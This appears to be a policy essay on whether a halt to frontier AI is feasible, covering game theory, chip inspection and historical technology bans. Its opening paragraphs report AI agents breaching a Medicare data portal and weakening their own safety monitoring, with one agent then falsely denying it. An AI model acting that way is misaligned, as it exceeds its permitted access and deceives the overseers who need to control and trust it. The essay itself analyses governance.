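OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The breach happened in June, but the Australian government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

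Four days after that count, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

The delays matter because companies largely control when people learn about these events. A company announces a new capability as soon as it can, often with a video, but may take months to disclose a dangerous failure, if it discloses it at all. Demonstrations of capability and value therefore reach the public sooner and more reliably than demonstrations of danger, so resistance to a halt starts building before support does. Mandatory incident reporting would reduce this advantage and would be much easier to pass than a halt.

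Foreign governments responded mainly through regulation. Australia began planning stricter rules. The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain their models. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market. A company that lost access would have a strong reason to be more careful, but it could continue training in America.

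No government responded to these incidents by ordering a company to stop developing frontier models, though the companies did pause some of their own work for weeks at a time.

### The president and the industry

Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he considered himself enough of a guardrail against rogue AI. He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for efforts to limit the technology. He also said the United States had to keep its lead over China (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026).

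ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026) notes that by then Altman was saying OpenAI would welcome a slower pace. Trump was defending the AI industry against a slowdown that its best-known executives had asked for. Rivalry with China can evidently sustain resistance to a slowdown even when some of the companies no longer oppose it.

In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. But few people thought either party would handle AI better, so neither party had much to gain yet from making it their main issue.

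The industry has also spent heavily on politics. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Silicon Valley investors and executives were putting more than $100 million into a network of political groups, led by Leading the Future, to oppose strict AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. But in February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

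One side far outspent the other, but even Anthropic's side wanted regulation rather than a halt. No large company has a commercial reason to pay for a campaign to stop its own research. If wealthy donors are divided between light regulation and somewhat stricter regulation, supporters of a halt have to rely on volunteers and philanthropists.

The industry lost almost every local vote on data centres despite having far more to spend than the residents who opposed it. Its spending is probably more effective at influencing a complicated bill that few people read than at winning a vote on whether to build a data centre next to people's homes.

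### What the White House Accord does

On 29 September, about two weeks after calling AI risks a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with leading AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The White House added deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). These measures don't halt frontier development, and they slow it only by the time the new checks take.

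Using outside auditors resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, though an auditor may have less access than the embedded evaluators he described. The administration has not adopted his proposed limits on the speed of progress, and at the UN a week before the signing, Trump rejected international governance of AI.

Supporters of a halt could see the Accord as a start, because a president who had dismissed the risks was soon asking companies to manage them, and auditors could one day check whether a company had stopped training. But the Accord could also reduce pressure on the government. If another incident happens next spring, the administration can say that auditors are already at work and ask for time to see whether they succeed.

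### Closest to the closed middle

The record suggests that not every demonstration makes restriction harder. The US government took far stronger action against frontier models in 2026, when AI was impressive and profitable, than in 2023. Industry leaders who saw no use for a pause in 2023 asked for a slowdown in 2026, citing what AI had done in the meantime.

But support for a halt hasn't simply outgrown resistance either. The public's wish for a slower pace has hardly changed since 2023, regardless of what AI could do. Resistance grew as the industry gained customers and commitments, and as more officials came to see AI as a contest with China. In 2026 the government moved towards controlling who uses AI, which is compatible with wanting more of it.

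For these reasons the third case fits best, at a point where a halt is still impossible but a shock has begun to raise support. In the model, the summer's events might have added 1 to S at D = 5, raising S to 8 against resistance of 9. Those events were enough to bring about auditors, temporary limits on release and promises to slow down. A binding halt would take a considerably larger shock or a fall in resistance.

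US policy on milder restrictions has followed a similar path since 2023. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule for powerful models, and then his own administration began to control releases in mid-2026. The change of president explains at least the cancellation, so demonstrations don't explain all of these changes.

The comparison is least certain on whether there was an early opportunity for a halt. Most Americans already wanted AI to slow down in 2023, and an open letter that year asked for a pause, but no government came close to ordering one. Opposition to a halt was weaker than it is now, but so was organised demand for one. A halt may have been less disruptive then but still not politically possible.

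Resistance to a halt may not have levelled off. Most businesses have yet to profit much from AI, and each one that does could come to oppose a halt. But much of the resistance that matters now comes from one president, who has changed his AI policy quickly before. If he changed it again or left office, resistance could fall within months, even if AI kept getting more useful.

How people explain the next serious AI incident may affect support for a halt as much as how bad the incident is. If an AI system escapes its developers and causes a disaster on its own, stopping development is an obvious response. If Chinese hackers use AI to shut down American hospitals and harm just as many people, many politicians will conclude that America needs better AI to defend itself, and a halt could become less likely than it was before the attack.

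## Whether rival companies and countries would stop together

A government that wanted a halt would have to consider what its rivals would do, and AI companies ask the same about one another. The employees who signed July's statement wrote that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone. Axios called their situation a prisoner's dilemma, though Carlsmith thinks that description may be too pessimistic.

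### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet. In an AI race with the same structure, each side does better by racing whether or not the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Promises to stop are useless because each side gains by breaking its own, and only a penalty for racing would change the outcome.

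In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is better than a hare, so a hunter who trusts his partner waits for the stag. If he suspects his partner will leave to catch a hare, he does too, because he would catch nothing by waiting alone. The hunters therefore need to trust each other more than they need penalties for leaving.

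Carlsmith argues that AI development could be more like a stag hunt, because winning the race is worth little if the winner dies too.

### A worked example

In Carlsmith's example, two countries could build superintelligence. If your country rushes and builds it, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If both go slowly, the chance is 10%.

Give a world that your country leads a value of 1, a world that the two countries share a value of s, and extinction a value of 0. If the rival goes slowly, rushing is worth 0.5 to you and going slowly is worth 0.9s. Going slowly is better when

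0.9s > 0.5, or s > 0.56 (approximately).

So a government that thinks a shared world is at least 56% as good as one its country dominates should hold back for as long as its rival does.

If the rival rushes and you hold back, it wins, and you have a 40% chance of surviving in a world it leads. If you rush too, you might win, which would give you a 50% chance of surviving in a world you lead, so rushing is the better choice.

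Two more assumptions show how much trust going slowly requires. Suppose a shared world is worth 0.7 and a world the rival leads is worth 0.2, and each country has an even chance of winning a race. Your choices are then worth:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.29 |

This game is a stag hunt. Going slowly is the better choice only if you think the rival is at least 62% likely to go slowly too. If a shared world were worth 0.5 instead of 0.7, the payoff when both go slowly (top left) would fall to 0.45, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

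A prediction that the other side won't pause can be self-fulfilling, because each side's decision depends so much on what it expects the other to do. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury's position in September was "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Chinese officials who read that have less reason to pause themselves.

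A halt that works only if every developer keeps to it is harder to sustain with more developers. If five developers each have a 90% chance of keeping to it, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 59%. With ten developers it is 35%. Companies far behind the frontier don't matter much at first, so not every AI developer has to take part from the start.

### When one side doesn't believe in the danger

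Both players in the example take extinction seriously, but suppose one government thinks there is no such risk. If its rival goes slowly, rushing is worth 1 to the sceptic and going slowly is worth 0.7, so the sceptic rushes. It may not even want an agreement, because with the same values as before, it prefers a race to a shared world if it puts its own chance of winning above about 63%. A cautious government that understands that the sceptic will rush will do the same, since going slowly alone is its worst option.

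A government doesn't need to accept Carlsmith's 50% to want a deal, but it does need to see considerable danger. Suppose, as in his example, that going slowly together always cuts the risk to a fifth. If a shared world is worth 0.7, a government should hold back alongside its rival only if it thinks rushing carries at least a 35% risk of extinction. Very few politicians think the risk is that high. If a shared world is worth 0.9, a 12% risk is enough. Governments therefore need to see much less danger to support an agreement that both sides would be comfortable living under.

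President Trump is close to the sceptic in this example. He has called AI risks a hoax and says that America is winning. For now, his disbelief is a bigger obstacle to the agreement than distrust of China. Inspectors could reassure a president who feared that China would cheat, but they can't give Trump a reason to want the agreement.

Carlsmith points out that someone who doubts that AI will cause human extinction might still want restraint for other reasons, such as stopping a rival from gaining military supremacy or keeping terrorists from making biological weapons.

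### Companies waiting for one another

A national government can make its own companies stop together by passing a law that binds all of them. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this. A regulator could review each company's evidence that its next model was safe, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft, without revealing the company's secrets to its rivals. Until such a law exists, each company has to decide how to respond to its rivals.

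In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if others verifiably did, but its conditions were demanding. It said a meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories, in several countries, to stop on the same terms, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. It also wanted a way to ensure that nobody could use the slowdown to get ahead in secret. That week, OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments and "not private companies acting alone" should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

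By September OpenAI had moved closer to Anthropic's position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for international standards on when development should slow or stop. He also promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on any system it couldn't make safe enough, without making this depend on its competitors. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes.

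OpenAI's short training pauses in 2026 were a small trial of stopping alone, and Anthropic did not follow. The pauses had drawbacks for OpenAI, which said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays" and that its new monitoring took about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

OpenAI did little to invite others to join its two-week pause. It published the details only after the pause had ended, and outsiders had no way to check that it had stopped. Sam Altman later told the UN Security Council that the company had slowed down before and would do so again. This weakens the claim that competition prevents any company from stopping, but only for pauses so short that a rival gains no more than a couple of weeks.

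### Why a halt needs every great power

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman explains why one unwilling country could undermine a halt. He imagines AI and robots that can do nearly all work. If the United States refused to allow the new factories and power plants, and the United Arab Emirates could multiply its income a hundredfold by allowing them, he expects the Emirates would go ahead. The boom could begin on its own territory and then spread to trading partners, the oceans and eventually space, so even a small country could capture most of the gain. By contrast, a country that alone permits nuclear power or genetically modified crops captures only a little of the benefit that the rest of the world gives up.

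Fear of falling behind militarily adds to the pressure to keep going. Shulman thinks a country with a vastly larger automated industry could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile and send tiny drones to find and sabotage nuclear weapons. Its rivals could then no longer rely on nuclear deterrence. He notes that worries about safety don't automatically favour caution, because people can also argue that it would be frightening if another country went at full speed.

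He concludes that the great powers would all have to agree. If they could find a way to limit the fear of a sudden military advantage, he thinks the world "could see a significant slowdown", though he doubts that it would restrict growth drastically. One reason for hope is that each bloc would probably dislike being militarily helpless more than it would like having helpless rivals. The worked example fits this, since it values a shared world at 0.7 and an even chance of leading or being led at 0.6. A government unsure of winning would therefore take the deal even if it did not fear AI itself.

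The argument about permissive countries is weaker against an early halt, because in Shulman's example the Emirates already has AI that can run an economy. If nobody has built such a system yet, the permissive country has to invent it, which would take large numbers of advanced chips from companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States. Those countries' governments could block the sales. China is different because it has its own frontier companies and is trying to make its own chips.

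### What China has said and agreed to

In his September essay, Amodei asked for cooperation with China on slowing AI down. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

Chinese officials responded mainly to the second request. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to hold back Chinese AI (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)).

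They had grounds for suspicion. In US Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

In the worked example, s would be low for China under an agreement that kept it permanently in second place. If s were below 0.56, Chinese leaders would have reason to race even if they accepted Carlsmith's estimates of the danger and knew that America had stopped. Chip controls may give American companies a longer lead, and they could use some of that time to work on safety, but the controls also make it harder to persuade Chinese leaders to agree to a joint halt.

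Chinese leaders talk about the dangers of AI. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Developing countries that expect cheap Chinese models will want to know what they would get in return for supporting a halt.

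The United States and China have meanwhile started to negotiate. At their first dialogue on AI, in September, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). By the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

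Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they did agree that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

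None of these agreements requires either country to develop AI more slowly. Keeping people involved in military decisions demands little of them, and outsiders would find compliance very hard to check. The incident channel may be more useful, because if Beijing warned that Chinese AI agents had escaped, American officials could hardly dismiss the warning as a company's marketing.

China may well refuse to pause, as the Treasury predicts. But Trump has rejected a slowdown altogether, so nobody has tested the prediction by offering China a deal.

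### Whether demonstrations help rivals agree

A demonstration of danger makes agreement easier. Suppose it persuades a government that rushing carries a 50% risk of extinction rather than 20%, and that going slowly together would still cut the risk by four fifths. Before the demonstration, the government should hold back only if a shared world is worth at least 83% as much to it as the world it would get if it rushed and humanity survived, but afterwards the threshold falls to 56%.

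Demonstrating capability has the opposite effect, because it makes leading look more attractive than sharing. If the value a government places on a shared world falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and it sees a 50% risk, it will race even if its rival has stopped. AI agents that can break into other companies' computers are evidence of both the danger of AI and the advantage of leading in it.

In 2026 the two governments both cooperated and competed more. They opened talks on AI within months of the attack on Hugging Face, while the United States kept tightening its chip controls. Bessent defended the agreement on military AI and, in the same interview, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. So far the governments have cooperated on hotlines and principles, which require them to give up little, and competed over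 chips, which matter much more for a halt.

Evidence of danger also has to convince both governments. The attack on Hugging Face helped change Amodei's mind, but the Global Times treated his essay about it as a trick. An accident at a Chinese company, or an experiment that scientists in both countries could repeat, would probably do more to convince both governments than another alarming report from California.

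If a halt came before such evidence, both sides would see little to gain from cheating but also little reason to sign. Early action looks more promising for enforcement.

### How inspectors could check

In the worked example, a government needs to be at least 62% sure that its rival is going slowly. Inspectors could provide that confidence without catching every violation, as long as they detect a serious one before it gives the cheating side a decisive lead.

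The chip industry is a good place for rivals to start checking whether the others have stopped. AI chip production depends on ASML and TSMC, so a few companies' records could show roughly how many chips exist and who bought them. Big data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s use about 70 megawatts at full power, as much as nearly 60,000 American homes, and cooling adds more.

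Small clusters are easier to hide, so inspectors would need to follow the chips themselves. MIRI's draft treaty would have governments do this roughly as follows:

1. Each country declares its AI chips and moves every cluster above the size limit, equivalent to 16 H100s, into monitored facilities.
2. Inspectors monitor chip production, so that new chips go only to those facilities.
3. The operators declare what their chips are doing. Inspectors check with visits, cameras and measurements of electricity use, and they can rerun some of the work to see whether the results match.
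4. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers look for hidden chips and banned research, and inspectors can demand to see a suspicious site.
5. If a country builds dangerous AI anyway, the others can respond with measures that go as far as sabotaging or destroying its facilities.

The draft sets its limits well below the frontier to give inspectors time to find anyone who cheats. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as four electric kettles, too little for a satellite to detect. But running at a typical 40% of their top speed, they would need about five years to complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most the draft allows. A thousand hidden chips, worth about $30 million, could do it in a month, but they would need nearly eight years for a run of 10<sup>26</sup>, about the size of today's largest.

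The last step in the list, attacking a data centre, is the most dangerous because it could start a war. Carlsmith still thinks the threat of an attack could help preserve an agreement if a country expelled the inspectors. He suggests that countries might deliberately build approved data centres where others could easily attack them.

If an agreement lets development restart under supervision, somebody has to judge whether the next model is safe, and may need to see its design to do so. Carlsmith expects American officials to assume that whatever an international inspector learns will soon reach the Chinese government. The leading country would then risk giving away its advantage each time it asked for permission. A plain stop avoids this problem and is easier to inspect, because inspectors only need to know that the chips aren't training anything large. But plain stops are less popular than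 pauses with a clear way to end them, so they may be harder to adopt.

Shulman says governments would have to set up AI hardware tracking years before they needed it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in August that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare ways for the two countries to check each other. It also recommended that countries with national AI institutes develop the techniques together.

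They also have a reason to hurry. According to Bessent, China has ordered few of the H200 chips that American companies may sell it, because it is trying to build its own chip industry. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If it catches up, ASML's and TSMC's records will no longer show where the world's advanced chips are, and a halt will depend on inspectors getting into Chinese factories. American export controls slow China down but also encourage it to stop relying on the supply chain that makes inspection practical.

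### Why better algorithms favour starting early

Chip tracking becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because a cheat then needs fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If the leading country stops and a secret project has a fraction f of its computing, the project catches up after

t = h × log<sub>2</sub>(1/f),

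where h is the halving time. With a tenth of the computing, it needs a little over two years. With a hundredth, it needs about four and a half. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range for the halving time of 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the computing could need anything from about 17 months to nearly four years.

A halt would probably lengthen the halving time, partly because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. The halving time could shorten again if people kept using existing models to do research.

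The research ban in MIRI's draft would cover work that makes cheating easier, such as methods for training a model on many small computers in different places. But a government can hide a few dozen researchers much more easily than a data centre. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out such projects everywhere would itself be frightening. He guesses that a large coalition could do without it for at least a few years by concentrating on chips and lowering the legal limits as algorithms improved.

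The sooner a halt begins, the longer such a system can last. Suppose that training a dangerous model would take 10<sup>28</sup> operations with today's algorithms and that secret projects could manage 10<sup>25</sup>. They would need algorithms a thousand times as efficient, which means halving the required operations about ten times. If a halt doubled the time each halving takes to 16 months, a halt that began today would keep secret projects from building the model for about 13 years. If governments waited two years, three of those halvings would happen at the old speed before the halt began, and it would last only about nine years.

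These numbers are invented, and a halt might slow research much less than this. The example also leaves out the extra untracked chips that people would buy during the two years, which would shorten the protection further.

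## What earlier attempts to stop a technology show

History only partly supports the Collingridge dilemma's implication that technologies are easiest to stop early. Several early restrictions held, but mostly on technologies that few governments or companies badly wanted. A few restrictions worked even though they came long after the technology had proved itself. A technology's usefulness in war seems to predict the outcome better than the timing of the restriction does.

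### Restrictions that came before the technology was in use

By the 1980s, armies used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and similar devices could have blinded soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) campaigned for one. Most governments ignored the idea at first because they thought blinding lasers were science fiction. In early 1995, two such weapons went on the market. The US Defense Department cancelled its own research programme, and governments adopted a ban that October. By July 2024, 110 states had ratified it, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

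The legal scholar Crootof reported in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that no country had used a blinding laser in war in the twenty years since they were banned. She thinks the ban held because armies gave up little. The treaty forbids only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers to aim weapons, to dazzle people temporarily and even to kill them.

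Governments agreed to this ban after the weapon began to look real but before anyone had used it. An article published by the ICRC (2019) calls this period a "viability window". Before it opens, the danger seems imaginary, and campaigners struggle to make anyone care. If AI follows the same pattern, a halt would be easiest when dangerous systems look close but few people depend on them yet.

Much the same governments twice considered much the same ban on bombing from the air, which makes their decisions unusually easy to compare. In 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, several powers agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Balloons were then too inaccurate to be much use. When governments met again in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and opposed a general renewal. Britain, which had refused to ratify the 1899 ban, now wanted it extended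 because it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. Italian forces bombed Libya from an aeroplane in 1911, and by the end of the First World War all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

A ban on dropping bombs from the air was easier to agree on in 1899, before useful aircraft existed, but it didn't survive their arrival. The ban covered only dropping bombs, so inventors could keep improving aircraft, and each improvement gave armies another reason to abandon the ban. A halt on frontier AI would also stop improvements to the technology itself, which should help the halt last longer.

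Campaigners have tried to repeat the laser ban's success with autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They began more than a decade ago, when such weapons were rare, but have not won a ban. Crootof predicted in 2015 that they would not. She listed a dozen traits that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, such as the weapon being ineffective, armies having other ways to do the same job, and violations being easy to spot. Only one of these traits, public activism, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons, and starting early didn't make up for the lack of the others.

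### How protesters stopped two climate experiments

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, usually with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts its potential benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at $1 billion to $10 billion. No country has deployed it, and opponents have prevented even small experiments.

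A British team announced an outdoor geoengineering test, called SPICE, in September 2011. It postponed the test within weeks, after bad publicity, and more than 50 organisations eventually signed a letter against it. The team cancelled the test in 2012. Its leader blamed a conflict of interest, because some of the engineers had applied for a patent on a stratospheric balloon.

Harvard's SCoPEx project planned a test flight over northern Sweden in 2021 that wouldn't have released any particles. That February, the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that Harvard cancel it. About a month later, the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and it never took place. Harrison (2023) estimates in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that protest raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points for SCoPEx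 and by 10 to 30 for SPICE. He spent only a few hours on each case, so these are rough guesses.

Both projects were based at universities, which are probably easier to embarrass than a company with billions of dollars invested. Harrison concludes that the best time to protest against AI might have been the 2010s, when universities dominated the research.

Opponents of geoengineering have delayed it for decades but haven't permanently stopped it. Restraint has depended heavily on what scientists think of the technology. Researchers treated the idea as taboo for about three decades after it was proposed in 1974. The taboo broke in 2006, and AI Impacts reports that the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold within two years. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, announced funding for work that included small outdoor experiments.

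### The seven-month pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks better, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

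The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but that the most dangerous experiments should remain off limits. The US government issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen. In 1982 it approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

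The pause before the Asilomar conference lasted about seven months. It covered only some experiments, few laboratories could do them, and scientists knew they would soon meet to discuss what came next. The timing also helped, because the technique had just been shown to work and no industry yet depended on it. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short pause with a clear end, but a much weaker one for a long halt, because the scientists who stopped wanted to resume their work and had good reason to expect that they could.

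### Keeping the atomic bomb secret, then trying to share it

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep nuclear weapons from Germany before anyone had built one. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Szilard saw that fission might make a bomb possible, and early in 1939 he asked colleagues abroad not to publish their results. A group in Paris refused and published evidence that a chain reaction might work.

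Szilard and his allies had more success in America, where journals began holding back papers on fission in 1940. According to Grace, scientists could still submit a paper and have the date recorded, to claim credit later. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

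*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Grace judged that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. In another, Toby Ord pointed out that Soviet spies got into the American bomb project despite tight security. He inferred that rivals would also stay close behind a leading AI developer, leaving little time for safety work just before powerful AI arrives. This is a serious problem for any plan to develop AI quickly and pause only at the end.

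After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, governments considered proposals that would have sounded naive a few years earlier. In 1946 the United States presented one of them, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. Under it, an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and run all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

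According to the studies Hatz reviews, Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and fears for national sovereignty weakened support. Soviet leaders also saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Chinese officials made a similar complaint in September about Amodei's proposal to slow AI down while keeping advanced chips from China.

The bomb had created support for international control but had also given Stalin a strong reason to refuse it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than two decades later, once each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. It has worked better than many people expected. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, note that forecasts at the time put the number of nuclear-armed states at 25 to 30 within a few decades; there are nine today.

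### Japan gave up guns after using them

Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns when Japan invaded Korea in 1592. After Tokugawa Ieyasu took control of all Japan in 1603, his government moved the gunsmiths to one city and allowed almost no orders except its own. It also paid them salaries whether or not they made guns, so they had much less reason to resist. Gun production shrank to a few hundred a year and stayed low for about 250 years.

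Japan's limits on firearms are among the longest-lasting weapons restrictions on record, and they came well after guns had been shown to work. Scharre and Lamberth attribute them to unusual circumstances. Japan had a single government and a samurai culture that favoured the sword, and it was largely cut off from foreign rivals.

Japan could do without advanced guns only until a country that had them threatened it. When American warships arrived in 1853 to force Japan to open to trade, its coastal cannons were more than 200 years old. They fired shot weighing six to eight pounds, while the American guns fired 64-pound shot. The Japanese government fell in 1867, and its successor rushed to build a modern army.

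### Why nuclear power stalled

Nuclear power was supplying electricity in several countries when public opposition grew. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected it to provide more than half of America's electricity by 2000. Its share has instead stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s, according to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Italy turned against nuclear power after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

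The restrictions on nuclear power lasted for several reasons. Opponents could point to memorable accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. People blame regulators for approving a reactor that later fails, but rarely credit them for one that runs safely. Construction costs also usually fall as builders gain experience. Because fewer plants were being built, builders gained less of it, so nuclear power stayed expensive and even fewer companies wanted it.

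Rules in a few countries also seem to have slowed research elsewhere. Heninger points out that countries building nuclear reactors today still mostly use designs from before 1970. This is some evidence that an American halt would slow AI development in other countries too.

One reader of Heninger's essay objected to its comparison of AI with nuclear power because a nuclear plant takes far longer to pay off. A company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians who restrict AI would be giving up benefits that are much closer.

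Halt advocates also cite ordinary regulation. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the United States strictly regulates drugs, housing, childcare and hairdressing. These rules show that governments often slow useful industries, sometimes too much. But none of the rules required China's agreement, and American security doesn't depend on leading the world in industries like hairdressing.

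### Holdouts and military exposure

Two tests drawn from Shulman's argument about the great powers sort these cases better than their dates do. The first is whether a country that refused to join could capture most of the benefit, and the second is whether those who gave up the technology would be militarily exposed. The table applies both tests, with some hindsight, and briefly adds four more cases.

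| Technology | What happened | Could one holdout capture most of the benefit? | Would abstainers be exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before use** | | | |
| Blinding lasers | Banned in 1995; the ban has held | No, they add little | Hardly |
| Bombing from balloons | Five-year ban in 1899; lapsed as aircraft improved | Yes, in a war | Yes |
| Solar geoengineering | Opponents stopped two experiments; research continues | No, other countries would share the cooling | No |
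| Mirror-image bacteria, built from reversed versions of life's molecules | In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that they could evade immune defences and urged others not to make them; discussions of limits followed in 2025 | No, they have few uses that safer chemistry can't serve | Probably not |
| **At first demonstration** | | | |
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments stopped for seven months, then resumed under rules | Partly, by leading a new industry | Slightly |
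| Heritable human gene editing | A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison; most scientists have held back | No, any gains would take a generation | No |
| **After demonstration** | | | |
| Guns in Japan | Nearly disappeared for 250 years | No, while one government ruled | Not until foreign warships came |
| Nuclear weapons | Secrecy and the Baruch Plan failed; a later treaty slowed their spread | Yes, by threatening others | Yes |
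| Biological weapons | Banned in 1972; the Soviet Union kept a large secret programme | No, they are hard to control | Somewhat |
| Nuclear power | Stalled in some countries while others kept building | No | No |
| Genetically modified crops | Europe stopped approving new ones from about 1998 to 2004, while American farmers kept planting them | No | No |

The clearest failures were the attempts to stop balloon bombing and the early attempts to control nuclear weapons. In both cases, those who gave up the technology would have been vulnerable to those who kept it. When giving up a technology carried little such risk, people often managed some restraint even after it had proved useful. Shulman made a similar point about nuclear weapons in a comment on Sharpe's (2025) essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* Shulman supports international agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals, but he would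 oppose NATO destroying all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

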